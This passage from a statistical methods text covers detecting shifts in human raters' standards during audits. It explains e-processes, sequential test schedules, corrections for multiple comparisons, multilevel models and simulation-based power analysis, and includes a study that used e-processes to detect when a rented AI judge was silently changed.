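The analyst raises an alarm when the wealth reaches $20. Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville proved in 1939, justifies this threshold. For a bettor who starts with $1, never goes into debt and has no bets with a positive expected profit,

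P(wealth ever reaches c) ≤ 1/c

To see why, suppose the bettor quits on reaching $20. If the bets are fair, no rule for quitting can raise the expected wealth above the starting $1. The expected wealth is at least $20 times the probability of reaching $20, so that probability is at most 1 in 20. This limit holds however often the analyst checks the results and however long the audit lasts.

For the rater with 50 flips towards acceptable and 30 the other way, the bettor would end with $12.50, too little for an alarm, although McNemar's test gave p = 0.025. A split of 51 to 29 would give $20.90. A split of 40 to 40 would leave 8 cents, because a gain of 25% followed by a loss of 25% leaves 94% of the money. To detect shifts towards severity as well, the analyst gives 50 cents each to two bettors who bet in opposite directions, and adds up their wealth. For the 50 to 30 split, the total would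 be $6.30.

Sokolova and Sokolov (2026), in *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials*, apply the same update rule to pairs of patients and derive the stake that makes wealth grow fastest:

λ = (a − b)/(a + b)

Here a and b are the probabilities of the two kinds of flip. For a 5-point shift with 20% flips, they are 12.5% and 7.5%, so λ is 0.25. The bettor needs about 474 independent verdicts on average to reach $20. For an 80% chance of reaching it, the organisation must be prepared to collect about 700 verdicts, compared with 493 for a single one-sided test.

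The choice of stake affects power but not the false-alarm guarantee. In Sokolova and Sokolov's simulated trials, the best stake, 0.31, gave 72% power, compared with 12% for a stake of 0.10 and 59% for a stake of 0.50.

### One bet per round

Betting on single verdicts is safe for one rater whose flips are independent, but not for a panel with round effects. Suppose a news story temporarily raises acceptance by 2 points. Of the 960 flips in that month's 4,800 verdicts, 528 would go towards acceptable and 432 the other way. A bettor who staked 10% on each flip would turn $1 into about $120, and the organisation would mistake the story's temporary effect for strong evidence of a lasting shift.

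It is safer to bet once per round on the panel's acceptance rate. Let z be the rate's deviation from the baseline in standard errors and δ the shift the bettor expects, in the same unit. Each round then multiplies the wealth by

exp(δz − δ²/2)

This is a likelihood ratio, which compares a rise of δ with no change. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) shows that such ratios are valid bets. The formula assumes that round errors are independent and normally distributed, with a known standard error. A bettor who doubts that the errors are normal and the standard error is known can bet only on whether each month's rate will be above or below the baseline, but would then need at least five wins to reach $20, even with a stake of 90%.

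For the ten-month series, a bettor expecting a rise of 1 point would have 42 cents after month 5, $3.10 after month 9 and $4.50 after month 10. The CUSUM raised its alarm in month 9 partly because the organisation had set it to allow one false alarm every 60 rounds.

### What the guarantees cost

The next table compares rules that all cap the probability of a false alarm in either direction at 5% over a year of monthly rounds. It shows how far, in percentage points, the average of all rounds so far must be from the baseline to trigger an alarm. The last column gives the shift that each rule detects within the year with 80% power, assuming the full shift is present from the first round and the baseline is known exactly.

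| Rule | Month 1 | Month 3 | Month 6 | Month 12 | Minimum detectable shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test in month 12 | none | none | none | 1.1 | 1.62 |
| O'Brien and Fleming, 12 looks | 14.5 | 4.8 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.65 |
| Pocock, 12 looks | 5.2 | 3.0 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.86 |
| E-process betting on 2 points | 8.4 | 3.5 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 2.00 |

With O'Brien and Fleming's rule, the organisation can check the results every month and lose almost no power. It would need about 4% more data to match the power of the single test. Pocock's rule would need about 32% more, but it catches a large early shift sooner. The e-process would need about 50% more. It loses power because part of its 5% false-alarm allowance covers checks after month 12, so its actual false-alarm rate within the year is only about 2%.

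An uncertain baseline raises the minimum detectable shift much more than any of these rules does. When the baseline is an average of four rounds, the minimum detectable shift doubles to 3.2 points for the single test and roughly doubles for the others. The analyst needs to include the baseline's error in the calculation, because a baseline set too low produces false alarms here, as it does on a control chart.

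Published comparisons consistently show that e-processes lose power, but the size of the loss varies. In Sokolova and Sokolov's simulations with 20 looks, a planned schedule had 86% power and the e-process had 72%. Koning and van Meer give an example in which a single test has 91% power, a sequential test set to the true effect has 79%, and one that has to estimate the effect from the data has 47%. Holmes and Walker found 44% power for their e-process, compared with 90% for a single test. Much of the variation probably comes from how well the bets matched the true effect.

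The real advantage of an e-process is that nobody has to know in advance when the looks will happen or when the audit will end. When Sokolova and Sokolov checked after every pair of patients, the planned schedule's power fell to 10%, while the e-process had 75%. That drop is probably an artefact of testing after only a handful of patients, when the usual approximation for yes-or-no outcomes fails. Their recalibrated schedule still raised false alarms in 4.3% of trials instead of the intended 2.5%. With normally distributed data, even unlimited looks under an O'Brien and Fleming rule require only about 6% more data than a single test.

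The bettor also slowly loses money during a long audit without a shift. After two years of monthly bets on a 1-point rise, a typical bettor would have 5 cents left. If acceptance then rose by 1 point, that bettor would need about 50 months to reach $20, compared with 26 for a bettor starting afresh. The CUSUM in the previous section takes about 12 months to detect the same rise.

*E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) solves this by starting a new bettor with $1 in every round and adding up all the bettors' wealth. Raising an alarm when the total reaches $20 guarantees only that false alarms come at least 20 rounds apart on average, much as a control chart does. To keep the chance of ever raising a false alarm to at most 5%, the organisation can divide a single dollar among the starting dates, but the delay in detecting a shift then typically grows with the logarithm of the time before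 the shift.

### Li's test with an AI judge

In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) used an e-process to monitor an AI judge, a language model that scores another AI product's answers. Companies that rent such a judge may not notice when its supplier changes it. The judge scored a stream of 1,200 answers and, after every five, rescored one of 200 fixed answers that people had already rated. The e-process tracked the gap between the judge's score and the human rating. Because the fixed answers and their human ratings stayed the same, a lasting change in this gap had to come from the judge, as in an audit of human raters.

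Li used two bettors, one for each direction, on each of five qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. With ten bettors and a 10% limit on false alarms, the test raised an alarm only if one bettor multiplied its initial stake by 100. After 300 answers, Li replaced the judge, a version of Google's Gemini, with another version that scored up to 0.07 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. In another experiment, Li gave the original judge a stricter prompt.

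Li also ran two older methods on the same rescored answers. One, which Li describes as standard industry practice, was a rolling test repeated at the 5% level after every new score. The other was a Page–Hinkley detector, a relative of the CUSUM, with a threshold calibrated on 60 unchanged streams.

| Method | False alarms on unchanged streams | Detected lenient version | Detected strict prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
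| E-process | 3% | 97% | 97% |
| Rolling test | 75% | 73% | 73% |
| Calibrated detector | 8% | 8% | 65% |

In Li's main experiment, the e-process detected the lenient version in 60 of 60 runs. The 97% in this comparison probably leaves out two runs in which the alarm came before the change. The rolling test raised 16 of its 60 alarms before the change, so its apparent speed is weak evidence that it detects the change quickly.

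The calibrated detector's settings probably suited larger changes, since it detected every instance of a larger artificial shift. Its 8% detection rate therefore does not show that CUSUMs cannot detect small shifts.

The e-process also needed a lot of data, with a median delay of 498 answers, or about 100 rescored cases. When Li used only 50 fixed answers and rescored one after every 20 new answers, the e-process detected the lenient version in 4 of 60 runs. On a second dataset, of text summaries, the full design detected it in 50 of 60 runs.

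### From an AI judge to human raters

The mathematics applies to people too, but Li's detection rates do not, because they come from an AI judge that changed all at once and could rescore a case whenever Li wanted. Twelve people work more slowly, and their standards may move gradually and by different amounts.

Li could also calculate the baseline exactly, because the experiments used stored scores from the original judge. A human panel's baseline is only an estimate, and people may remember the repeated cases. Round effects that persist for several weeks can make the bets profitable even when there is no lasting change.

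For monthly rounds with a fixed end, a planned schedule with O'Brien and Fleming's limits is the better choice. The organisation gives up about 4% of its data's value and can still stop early for a large shift. The schedule's main weakness is that only very large shifts raise an alarm in the first few months. A CUSUM is better for an organisation that needs early warnings more than a firm cap on false alarms. If the organisation starts a new schedule every year, the cap also restarts, and the probability of at least one false alarm in five years of unchanged standards is up to 23%.

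An e-process suits fixed cases mixed into daily work, where the number of verdicts varies and managers may check the results at any time. If each rater judged seven fixed cases a day, each of the 400 cases would return after about 57 working days, which gives the rater time to forget it. The analyst should combine the panel's verdicts into one bet a week, or one a month if shared influences last that long. The organisation should expect to need roughly 40% to 50% more data than a single planned test would, and more still if it misjudges the size of the shift when choosing its bets.

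## Finding a shift confined to a few types of case

The rules for monthly checks all use the acceptance rate over all 400 cases, but standards may change on only some of them. Raters who review flattering answers every day might start to accept flattery without judging medical advice or computer code any differently. The organisation sorted its cases into 20 types of 20 before the audit, so the analyst can test each type separately. But each test uses only 20 cases, and running 20 tests raises the chance of a false alarm.

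### How an average hides a local shift

The rater in the earlier example becomes 20 points more lenient only on requests for flattery, which raises the overall acceptance rate by 1 point. With 400 pairs of verdicts, the pooled test would detect this shift in about 7% of audits.

An analyst who tests the 20 flattery cases alone avoids this dilution, but the standard error rises from 2.2 points to √(0.2/20), or 10 points. The shift is then two standard errors. If the analyst chose in advance to test only flattery, the usual limit of 1.96 standard errors applies and the power is 52%. To test all 20 types with an overall false-alarm rate of 5%, the analyst has to raise the limit to 3.02 standard errors (a Bonferroni correction), and the power falls to about 15%.

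| Test | Power with 400 pairs | Pairs needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled test | 7% | about 15,700 |
| All 20 types, with Bonferroni correction | 15% | 1,500 (75 per type) |
| Flattery only, named in advance | 52% | 40, all flattery |

These figures use a normal approximation, which overstates the power of the separate tests with only 20 pairs per type. Twenty pairs contain about four flips, and the mid-p version of McNemar's test needs at least nine, even if all are in the same direction, to reach the corrected significance threshold. With 75 pairs per type, the approximation is adequate.

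A panel of 12 raters supplies 240 pairs per type. If the raters' individual changes on flattery have a standard deviation of 6 points, as assumed earlier for the whole set, the standard error for flattery is √(3.00 + 8.33), or 3.4 points. A t-test on the 12 raters' changes, corrected for 20 types, would detect the 20-point shift in about 95% of audits. The pooled test would still detect it in about 8%, because most of its error comes from differences between raters.

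Opposite shifts can cancel out. If raters become 20 points more lenient on flattery and 20 points more severe on medical advice, and the two types of case are equally common, the overall approval rate does not change. A pooled test would then have no power to detect the shifts, however many verdicts it included. The organisation would approve more flattery and reject more sound medical answers, but its audit would show no change.

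In the study where Li monitored an AI judge with e-processes, one experiment directly compared pooled and separate monitoring. The judge stayed the same, while the AI product got worse only in the helpfulness of its answers to creative-writing requests. The judge scored a random share of the product's answers. One monitor tracked each of five qualities across all topics combined. The other tracked each of the 30 combinations of quality and topic separately, with a Bonferroni correction across them.

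| Decline | Share of answers scored | Pooled monitor detected it | Separate monitors detected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 10% | 0% | 2% |
| Mild | 20% | 0% | 50% |
| Mild | 30% | 0% | 73% |
| Severe | 20% | 32% | 88% |
| Severe | 30% | 42% | 95% |

Each figure comes from 60 runs. The exact rates depend on a small pool of bad answers, because Li simulated the mild decline by drawing repeatedly from 21 poor answers and the severe one by repeating a single answer. With 30% of answers scored, the detection rate of separate monitoring ranged from 0% to 100% across 28 combinations of topic and quality. Li's check on the judge pools all topics, which Li acknowledges makes it weak at detecting a judge that changes on only one of them.

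### Correcting for 20 tests

If nothing has shifted, 20 independent tests at the 5% level have a 64% chance of producing at least one false alarm, as Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009) calculate in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*. For one rater with 20 cases per type and no real change, the type with the largest difference would typically show a shift of about 21 points. An analyst who singled out flattery cases only after seeing such a difference would have no evidence of a real shift.

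The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so with 20 types each needs a p-value of 0.0025 or less. The probability of any false alarm is then at most 5%. Sture Holm's procedure gives the same guarantee with more power. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19, the next with 0.05/18 and so on, stopping at the first that exceeds its threshold.

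The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of alarms that are false. The analyst finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most 0.05 × k/20, then reports the k types with the smallest p-values. In the example below, the 15 types not shown have p-values above 0.05.

| Type | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
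|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | 0.0008 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| Medical advice | 0.0026 | 0.0025 | 0.00263 | 0.0050 |
| Legal advice | 0.0060 | 0.0025 | 0.00278 | 0.0075 |
| Computer code | 0.0095 | 0.0025 | 0.00294 | 0.0100 |
| Poetry | 0.0180 | 0.0025 | 0.00313 | 0.0125 |

With the Bonferroni correction, only flattery shows a significant shift. With Holm's method, medical advice does too, and with Benjamini–Hochberg, so do legal advice and computer code. The differences between methods are often small in practice. In a study of a programme for premature infants at eight sites, Gelman and colleagues count seven significant effects without a correction, six with Benjamini–Hochberg and five with Bonferroni.

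Holm is the better choice if each alarm leads to an expensive step such as retraining the panel or discarding training data. If an alarm only leads somebody to reread 20 cases, the organisation can tolerate a few false alarms among several real ones, and Benjamini–Hochberg will find more of the real shifts. When nothing has shifted, every alarm is false, so Benjamini–Hochberg, like Holm, limits the chance of any alarm to 5%.

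Results for different types are rarely independent, since a general change in one rater's verdicts affects all of them. Bonferroni and Holm remain valid whatever the correlation, while Benjamini–Hochberg's guarantee covers independence and certain kinds of dependence. None of the three corrects for a round effect that the standard errors leave out. If a news story raises acceptance by 5 points for every type, all 20 tests are biased in the same direction.

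To remove this bias, the analyst can compare each rater's change on one type with the same rater's change on the other 19. This cancels any change that affects all types equally, but it shows only relative shifts. If raters became more lenient on 19 types and stayed the same on medical advice, they would appear to have become more severe on medical advice. The analyst should therefore also report each type's own change.

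### Tests for different patterns

An analyst can test whether any type of case has shifted before testing which ones have. A single overall test can combine weak evidence from several types, even if none would pass a threshold corrected for multiple testing on its own. The best way to combine the evidence depends on how many types have shifted and by how much.

For each type of case, z is the shift divided by its standard error. The pooled test averages the 20 values of z. A test on the largest statistic uses only the z furthest from zero, much as Bonferroni does. A sum-of-squares test adds up the 20 values of z² and raises an alarm if the total exceeds 31.4. Shifts in opposite directions cannot cancel in this test because squares are never negative. The table gives each test's approximate power at a 5% false-alarm rate, assuming independent errors. For one rater with 20 cases per type, a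 standard error is 10 points.

| Real pattern | Average | Sum of squares | Largest statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 types up by 0.63 standard errors | 80% | 31% | 16% |
| Five types up by 2 standard errors | 61% | 78% | 59% |
| Three types up and two down by 2 standard errors | 7% | 78% | 59% |
| One type up by 4 standard errors | 15% | 65% | 85% |

*Global testing under sparse alternatives* (Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan, 2011) proves when each of these tests is best as the number of groups, p, becomes very large. The sum of squares is essentially optimal if more than about √p groups have shifted, and the largest statistic is if fewer than about p^(1/4) have. For 20 types, these boundaries would be about 4.5 and 2 types, but the theory describes much larger problems. The sum of squares can detect a single shifted group only if the shift is of the order of p^(1/4) standard errors, and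 the largest statistic only if it is of the order of √(2 log p). These thresholds are 32 and 5 with a million groups, but 2.1 and 2.4 with 20, which is too close to choose between the tests because the formulas leave out constants.

Between the two boundaries, neither test is optimal, and Arias-Castro and colleagues recommend higher criticism. The statistician John Tukey introduced it in 1976 lecture notes, and *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* (2004) showed that it works even when the analyst doesn't know how many effects are real or how large they are. The test counts how many results exceed a threshold and compares the count with what chance would produce. Suppose five of 20 types have shifts of more than 2 standard errors. Chance would produce 0.91 such types on average, with a standard deviation of 0.93, so the excess is (5 − 0.91)/0.93, or 4.4 standard deviations.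 Higher criticism repeats this for every threshold and takes the largest excess. Because it searches over thresholds, the analyst has to find its alarm limit by simulating audits with no shift.

Geneticists face the same choice when they test whether rare variants in a gene affect a disease. Their "burden" test adds up the variants, like the pooled test, and SKAT is a weighted sum of squares. *Association analysis of mitochondrial DNA heteroplasmic variants* reports simulations of both. When only 5% of variants had an effect, and four-fifths of those effects went in the same direction, SKAT had 91% power and a burden test had 53%. The two had similar power when a quarter or more of the variants had an effect.

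In the simulations in *RAREsim2*, SKAT was likewise much more powerful when effects went in opposite directions. It could also be more powerful when all effects went in the same direction, if many variants had no effect. A significant sum of squares with an insignificant average therefore doesn't show that some types became more lenient and others more severe. Verdicts may have shifted in one direction on only a few types, and averaging over all types may have diluted the shift.

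SKAT-O, a test that mixes the two statistics, aims to perform well in both situations. *Progress in methods for rare variant association* gives its formula as

U = (1 − ρ) × U(SKAT) + ρ × U(burden)

where ρ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the averaging test. It kept high power in all the *RAREsim2* scenarios, but lost a lot of power in one part of the mitochondrial study, so a combined test is not always a safe default.

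For an audit with 20 types, a simpler combination is enough. The organisation can use half of its 5% significance level for the pooled test and half for Holm-corrected tests of the separate types. For one rater, this split raises the pooled test's minimum detectable shift from 6.3 to 6.9 points, and the number of pairs per type needed to detect a 20-point local shift from 75 to 83. Unlike the sum of squares and higher criticism, this combination also shows which types to examine. An organisation that expects moderate shifts in several types could add one of those two tests, with its own share of the 5%.

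Identifying every affected type takes more data than detecting that something has changed. *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (2026) simulated data with five categories, two of which drifted. With 500 observations per sample, the test for any drift was decisive, but the method identified exactly the right two categories only 61% of the time. This rose to 83% with 1,000 observations and 98% with 5,000. An organisation should treat the list of types identified after an alarm as provisional, and should not assume that the others are unchanged.

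### Borrowing strength between types

A multilevel model estimates all 20 shifts together. It treats them as draws from a common distribution and pulls each estimate towards the overall average, most strongly where the data are noisy. If y is the measured shift for one type, σ its standard error, μ the average shift and τ the standard deviation of the real shifts between types, then

estimate = μ + [τ² / (τ² + σ²)] × (y − μ)

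Gelman and colleagues argue that a multilevel model usually makes corrections for multiple comparisons unnecessary. A Bonferroni correction widens the interval around each estimate but leaves the estimate unchanged, whereas a multilevel model changes the estimate itself. In their example of coaching for a US college entrance test at eight schools, one school's raw gain was 28 points, with a standard error of 15. The model reduced it to 11 because there was little evidence that the effect of coaching differed between schools.

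They also simulated eight schools with small real differences. An ordinary analysis found at least one significant difference between schools in 47% of simulations, and only 63% of its significant differences had the right sign. The multilevel model found at least one in 5% of simulations, and 89% of those it found had the right sign. They add that the usual corrections for multiple comparisons guard against the wrong error, since real effects are almost never exactly zero. This objection has some force in an audit, because every type of case has probably moved by a fraction of a point and the organisation cares about shifts large enough to do harm.

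But the model can shrink the kind of shift this audit is meant to find until it is undetectable. Suppose flattery has shifted by 20 points and the other 19 types have not shifted, so that μ is 1 point and τ² is 19 squared points. For one rater, σ² is 100 squared points and the weight on flattery's own result is 19/119, or 0.16. A measured shift of 20 points then gives an estimate of 4 points, with an uncertainty of 4 points. For the panel of 12, σ² is about 11.3 and the weight is 0.63. The estimate is 13 points, which understates the shift but is almost five times its uncertainty, so the panel still detects it.

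In practice the analyst doesn't know τ and has to estimate it from the same noisy results. With one rater, the estimate of τ could easily be zero, as it was for the eight schools under one estimation method. Every type would then get the same estimate of about 1 point, and the local shift would not show.

Medical researchers have studied this problem in basket trials, which test one drug on several small groups of patients with different cancers. *A comparison of Bayesian information borrowing methods in basket trials* (Daniells, Mozgunov and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial that planned 13 patients per cancer but recruited only seven with thyroid cancer. Borrowing information from other groups makes estimates for such small groups more precise, but it can pull the estimate for an unusual group away from its true value. It can also create false positives, because a group that responds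 strongly raises the estimates for groups that do not respond. If five types in the audit had shifted by 20 points and the other 15 had not shifted, one rater's model would typically make the unchanged types look about 3 points more lenient.

One remedy is the exchangeability–nonexchangeability model, which gives each type of case some prior probability, often 50%, of belonging with the others and otherwise estimates it separately. Suppose τ is 2 points for types that belong together, and a type that stands alone could plausibly have moved by 20 points either way. If one rater's measured shift on flattery were 20 points, the model would estimate a shift of about 11 points, compared with less than 2 if flattery had to belong with the others.

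Daniells and colleagues warn that when a group's probability of belonging is fixed at 50%, the model still borrows too much from groups that differ. Their version lowers that probability when the group's results look unlike the others, and excludes the group if the gap exceeds a set limit. In the audit, though, chance can also produce a measured shift of 20 points for one rater, and a model that can estimate types separately will shrink such false shifts less.

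A reasonable compromise is to use corrected tests to flag types of case that may have shifted, and a multilevel model to estimate the size of each shift. The raw estimate for a type that passed a strict threshold usually exaggerates the shift, and the model's shrinkage offsets some of that exaggeration. Reports should show both the raw and the shrunken estimates so that readers can see how much the result depends on the model.

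### Dividing the cases among types

A shift is usually more likely or more harmful in some types of case than in others, which weakens the reason for using equal numbers of each type. A wrong approval may do more harm in medical or legal advice than in poetry. Raters may also be more likely to change on the types they see most in their daily work, or on those with vague guidelines.

Suppose the organisation prioritises four types of case because of their stakes or the raters' exposure to them. The table shows the minimum detectable shift in one type for 12 raters and 400 cases. The calculations use t-tests and assume the same rater differences as before and no round effects.

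| Plan | Each of four priority types | Each of 16 other types |
|---|---|---|
| 20 cases each, equal limits | 16.5 points | 16.5 points |
| 60 cases or 10 cases, equal limits | 11.8 points | 21.7 points |
| 60 cases or 10 cases, with 4% of the 5% for priority types | 9.7 points | 25.7 points |

In the last plan, the organisation also divides the false-alarm rate unevenly. It tests each priority type at 1% and shares the remaining 1% among the other 16. It could drop those 16 types, but it would then learn nothing about a shift it hadn't foreseen. Even with unlimited cases, the minimum detectable shift for a priority type tested at 1% would stay at about 7 points because of the raters' individual changes.

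If priority types supply 240 of the 400 cases, the simple average no longer reflects an even mix. The analyst should average within each type, then weight the types equally or by their share of daily work. With equal weights, the panel's standard error rises only from 1.85 to 1.92 points.

Merging types into broader groups also gives each test more cases. Suppose an organisation merges its 20 types into five groups of four. For one rater, the corrected test would then detect a 20-point shift across all four types in a group about 92% of the time. With separate tests, at least one of the four types would reach significance about half the time. But if only one of the four had shifted, the group average would move by 5 points and the power would be about 6%, compared with 15% for a separate test. Merging therefore helps only when the merged types are likely to shift together, for example because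 the same page of the guidelines covers them.

### Searching for groups nobody defined

Raters' verdicts may shift on a kind of case that spans several of the predefined types, such as long answers that begin with an apology. An analyst can search for such groups by sorting the cases by length, tone, language and other features. The analyst will almost always find a group with a large apparent shift, because the search covers so many groups.

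The remedy is to find the group on one set of cases and test it on another. *Drift Localization using Conformal Predictions* (2026) explains that a model trained to choose the groups fits chance patterns in its data, so the same data cannot also be used to test the result.

Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, use such a split to find groups for which an AI model has become less accurate. An expert first sets the smallest group size and the smallest decline that would matter, so that the method does not flag trivial changes. The method then uses one part of the data to find a candidate group and the rest to test it.

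Researchers applied the method to a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital unexpectedly. When the model moved to a new hospital, its accuracy fell by 6.1% on average, but by 15.4% in one group that made up 42% of the new hospital's patients. The search pointed to a variable that counted emergency visits, and the researchers found that the two hospitals had extracted it differently. After they corrected this, differences in patient mix no longer caused a significant decline in any group.

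The hospitals supplied about 14,000 records in total, far more than an audit's 400 cases. Even with 8,000 simulated records from each of two settings, Singh and colleagues' method detected one kind of local decline in only 56% of trials. An audit can therefore realistically detect only large shifts in fairly large groups.

Before searching, the analyst could set aside a random half of the audit cases of each type. The analyst then searches the other 200 cases for one suspicious group, writes down its definition and predicted direction, and tests the matching cases in the reserved half. Because the analyst runs only one test on the reserved half, it needs no correction for the search.

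The split leaves only half of the cases for the final test, so it is worthwhile only when the search covers many groups. If the standard error falls with the square root of the number of cases, one test on half of them can detect a shift of 3.96 full-data standard errors with 80% power. With a Bonferroni correction and all the cases, the shift must be 3.86 standard errors to be detected with the same power across 20 predefined types, and 4.50 across 200 possible groups. The split becomes better at about 28 groups, if the search finds the right one.

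Auditing the same cases again is a poor substitute for using reserved cases. A group may stand out because its baseline verdicts were unusually severe by chance, and the next comparison would use the same baseline. If the group's apparent shift was 10 points and entirely due to chance, about half of it would come from the baseline, so the next round would show about 5 points on average. New cases avoid this problem only if the organisation collected baseline verdicts on them before the suspected change. The organisation should therefore store more cases than it plans to use and have the raters judge the reserved ones once at the start.

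### Checking many raters

Testing many raters separately creates the same problem as testing many types. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) looked for changes in annotators' accuracy in CIFAR-10H, a public set of human labels for small photographs. The 2,571 annotators each labelled 200 images in one session, and their accuracy averaged 94.9%. Between the first 100 images and the last 100, 18 people's accuracy fell by more than 10 points. Nine of them had passed the dataset's attention checks.

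They selected these people with a simple cut-off and report no correction for having examined 2,571 annotators. If every annotator had the average accuracy throughout, the difference between halves would have a standard deviation of 3.1 points, and about one person would fall by more than 10 points by chance, so most of the 18 declines would be real. But annotators differ in accuracy, and the scores of less accurate ones vary more by chance. Among people who are right 80% of the time, about 3 in 100 would fall that far by chance, so a group of 200 could account for six of the 18 declines.

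The individual records are better evidence than the cut-off. One annotator was almost perfect for about 120 images and then deteriorated sharply. Another's accuracy fell to about 15% for a short stretch and then recovered. Other annotators remained accurate on the same images, so harder images do not explain the declines. A simple cut-off was reasonable for Mou and colleagues, who wanted examples of changing experts for a simulation. An organisation that wanted to retrain or dismiss people would need a stricter rule. With a Bonferroni correction for 2,571 tests, an annotator of average accuracy would be flagged only after a fall of about 13 points.

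The correction is milder for the 12 raters in the running example. Without it, the chance of wrongly reporting a shift in at least one rater is 46%. A Bonferroni correction raises the minimum detectable shift for an individual rater from 6.3 to 8.3 points.

Testing every rater on every type would be far less practical, because it would require 240 tests with 20 pairs each, and the minimum detectable shift would be about 46 points even by the optimistic normal approximation. The organisation should test each type with all raters pooled, and each rater with all types pooled. It should use the 240 separate results only to decide which cases to discuss with a rater who has already shifted overall.

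## Testing the audit design by simulation and with planted shifts

The formulas so far deal with one difficulty at a time, but a real audit combines few raters, yes-or-no verdicts, missing data and several alarm rules. In a simulation-based power analysis, an analyst generates thousands of artificial audits with these features before collecting any verdicts, runs the planned analysis on each and counts the alarms. Once the audit is running, the organisation can also plant a shift by creating one on purpose to see whether the audit finds it.

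### Where the simple formulas fail

Medical trials that assign whole hospitals or clinics to a treatment have few independent units, like an audit with few raters. Kahan, Forbes and colleagues (2016), in *Increased risk of type I errors in cluster randomised trials*, simulated such trials with a treatment that had no effect. With six clusters (hospitals, say), two common methods of analysing individual patients raised false alarms in about 8.5% and 18.5% of trials instead of 5%. Both rates were still slightly too high with 70 clusters. Standard small-sample corrections kept the rate below 5.2%, as did analysing one average per cluster. Testing one net shift per rater, as in the earlier sections, is equivalent to analysing one average per cluster.

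Yes-or-no outcomes make the problem harder to correct. Hyun, Idu and colleagues (2026), in *Increased risk of type I errors for detecting heterogeneity of treatment effects*, simulated trials with 12 clinics and tested whether a treatment worked differently in two groups of patients, such as men and women. This corresponds to comparing a reviewing panel with a comparison panel, with raters in place of clinics and two rounds in place of the two patient groups. A model that let clinics differ in their overall level, but not in the gap between the groups, produced false alarms in 13.8% of trials, or 21.0% if the clinics varied in size. The same mistake in an audit would be to let raters differ in leniency but assume that they all change equally. A model that also let the gap vary reduced the rates to 6.0% and 6.8%, still slightly above 5%. In a real trial with 12 clinics, switching to this model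 changed a p-value from 0.01 to 0.64.

Verdicts missing at random do little harm, since losing a fifth of the cases barely changes the precision of a 12-rater panel, but the harm can be much greater if raters skip the cases they find awkward. For example, if the unchanged rater with 40 flips in each direction leaves blank ten of the cases that would have flipped to unacceptable, 40 flips to acceptable and 30 to unacceptable remain. The acceptance rate on the 390 completed cases then seems to have risen by 2.6 points.

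Alarm rules can also behave unexpectedly. In *Run Charts Revisited*, Anhøj and Olesen (2014) simulated rules for run charts, which plot a measurement around its median. They found the "trend rule" virtually useless for detecting a steady drift, which it was designed to detect. A later simulation, *Diagnostic Value of Run Chart Analysis*, found that one published set of rules produced so many false positives that its value was questionable.

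### The simulation step by step

Card and colleagues describe a general recipe: write down a process that generates data, choose the test, generate many datasets and count the significant results that point in the right direction. For an audit, the threshold model can supply the process. The probability that rater r accepts case i in round t is

p = Φ(q(i) − s(r,t) + u(t))

where u is the round effect, and q and s are the case's quality and the rater's standard, in the same units as before.

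1. **Set the inputs from a pilot.** In the running example, case quality averages 0.57 units above the raters' standard and has a standard deviation of 2, which gives about 60% acceptance and 20% flips. One percentage point of acceptance on this mix is worth about 0.058 units. Severity that varies by 4 points from round to round therefore has a standard deviation of 0.23, and round effects of 1.5 points have one of 0.09.
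2. **Generate unchanged audits.** The computer draws the cases once, draws each rater's severity and each round effect, generates all the verdicts and deletes some in the pattern seen in the pilot.
3. **Tune the alarm rules.** The analyst runs every planned rule on these audits and adjusts the limits until the share of audits with any false alarm matches the permitted rate. For a control chart, the target can be the average run length. A fresh batch of unchanged audits then checks the limits.
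4. **Add a shift.** The computer lowers s by a chosen amount for all cases at once, gradually over the rounds, or for one type of case only.
5. **Count detections and delays.** The analyst records the share of audits with an alarm in the right direction after the shift began, and how many rounds each alarm took. Audits without an alarm stay in the count, because the average delay among successful detections alone makes a weak rule look fast.
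6. **Repeat for each design.** Every competing alarm rule should receive the same simulated verdicts, so that luck affects them all alike.
7. **Repeat with less favourable assumptions**, such as larger round effects, more flips, raters who leave, or noise that carries over from month to month.

*Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care*, a study of hospital quality, followed steps 3 to 5 for a CUSUM. It set the limits by simulation, then checked the alarm rates on 2,000 unchanged and 2,000 deteriorating runs. Tuning has to come before any comparison of power because, as Morris, White and Crowther (2019) warn in *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods*, the power of a test that does not control its false alarms needs cautious interpretation.

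A rate p estimated from N simulation runs has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/N). With 1,000 runs, that is 1.3 points for a power of 80% and 0.7 points for a false-alarm rate of 5%, so 1,000 simulated audits with no shift cannot reliably distinguish a rule with a 5% false-alarm rate from one with a 6% rate. With 10,000 runs, the standard error for the false-alarm rate falls to 0.2 points. *A Dual Evaluation for Music Transcription* (2026) used 300 runs to plan a listening study that would rank systems correctly at least 90% of the time. The estimate for 80 participants was 92%, with an interval from 89% to 95%, so the true rate could have been just below the target, and the study recruited 106 participants.

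The planted changes should resemble how people's judgments change. *Detecting rater bias using a person-fit statistic* varied the direction of the bias, the number of biased raters (from one to six) and the share of each biased rater's ratings that were affected (from 10% to 60%). It used 1,000 runs for each of the 72 combinations. Mou and colleagues instead based the shape of the change on three real annotators. One improved at first, stayed almost perfect for most of the session, declined in the second half and then partly recovered. An audit could use the shapes of these curves but not their speed, because they cover a single session.

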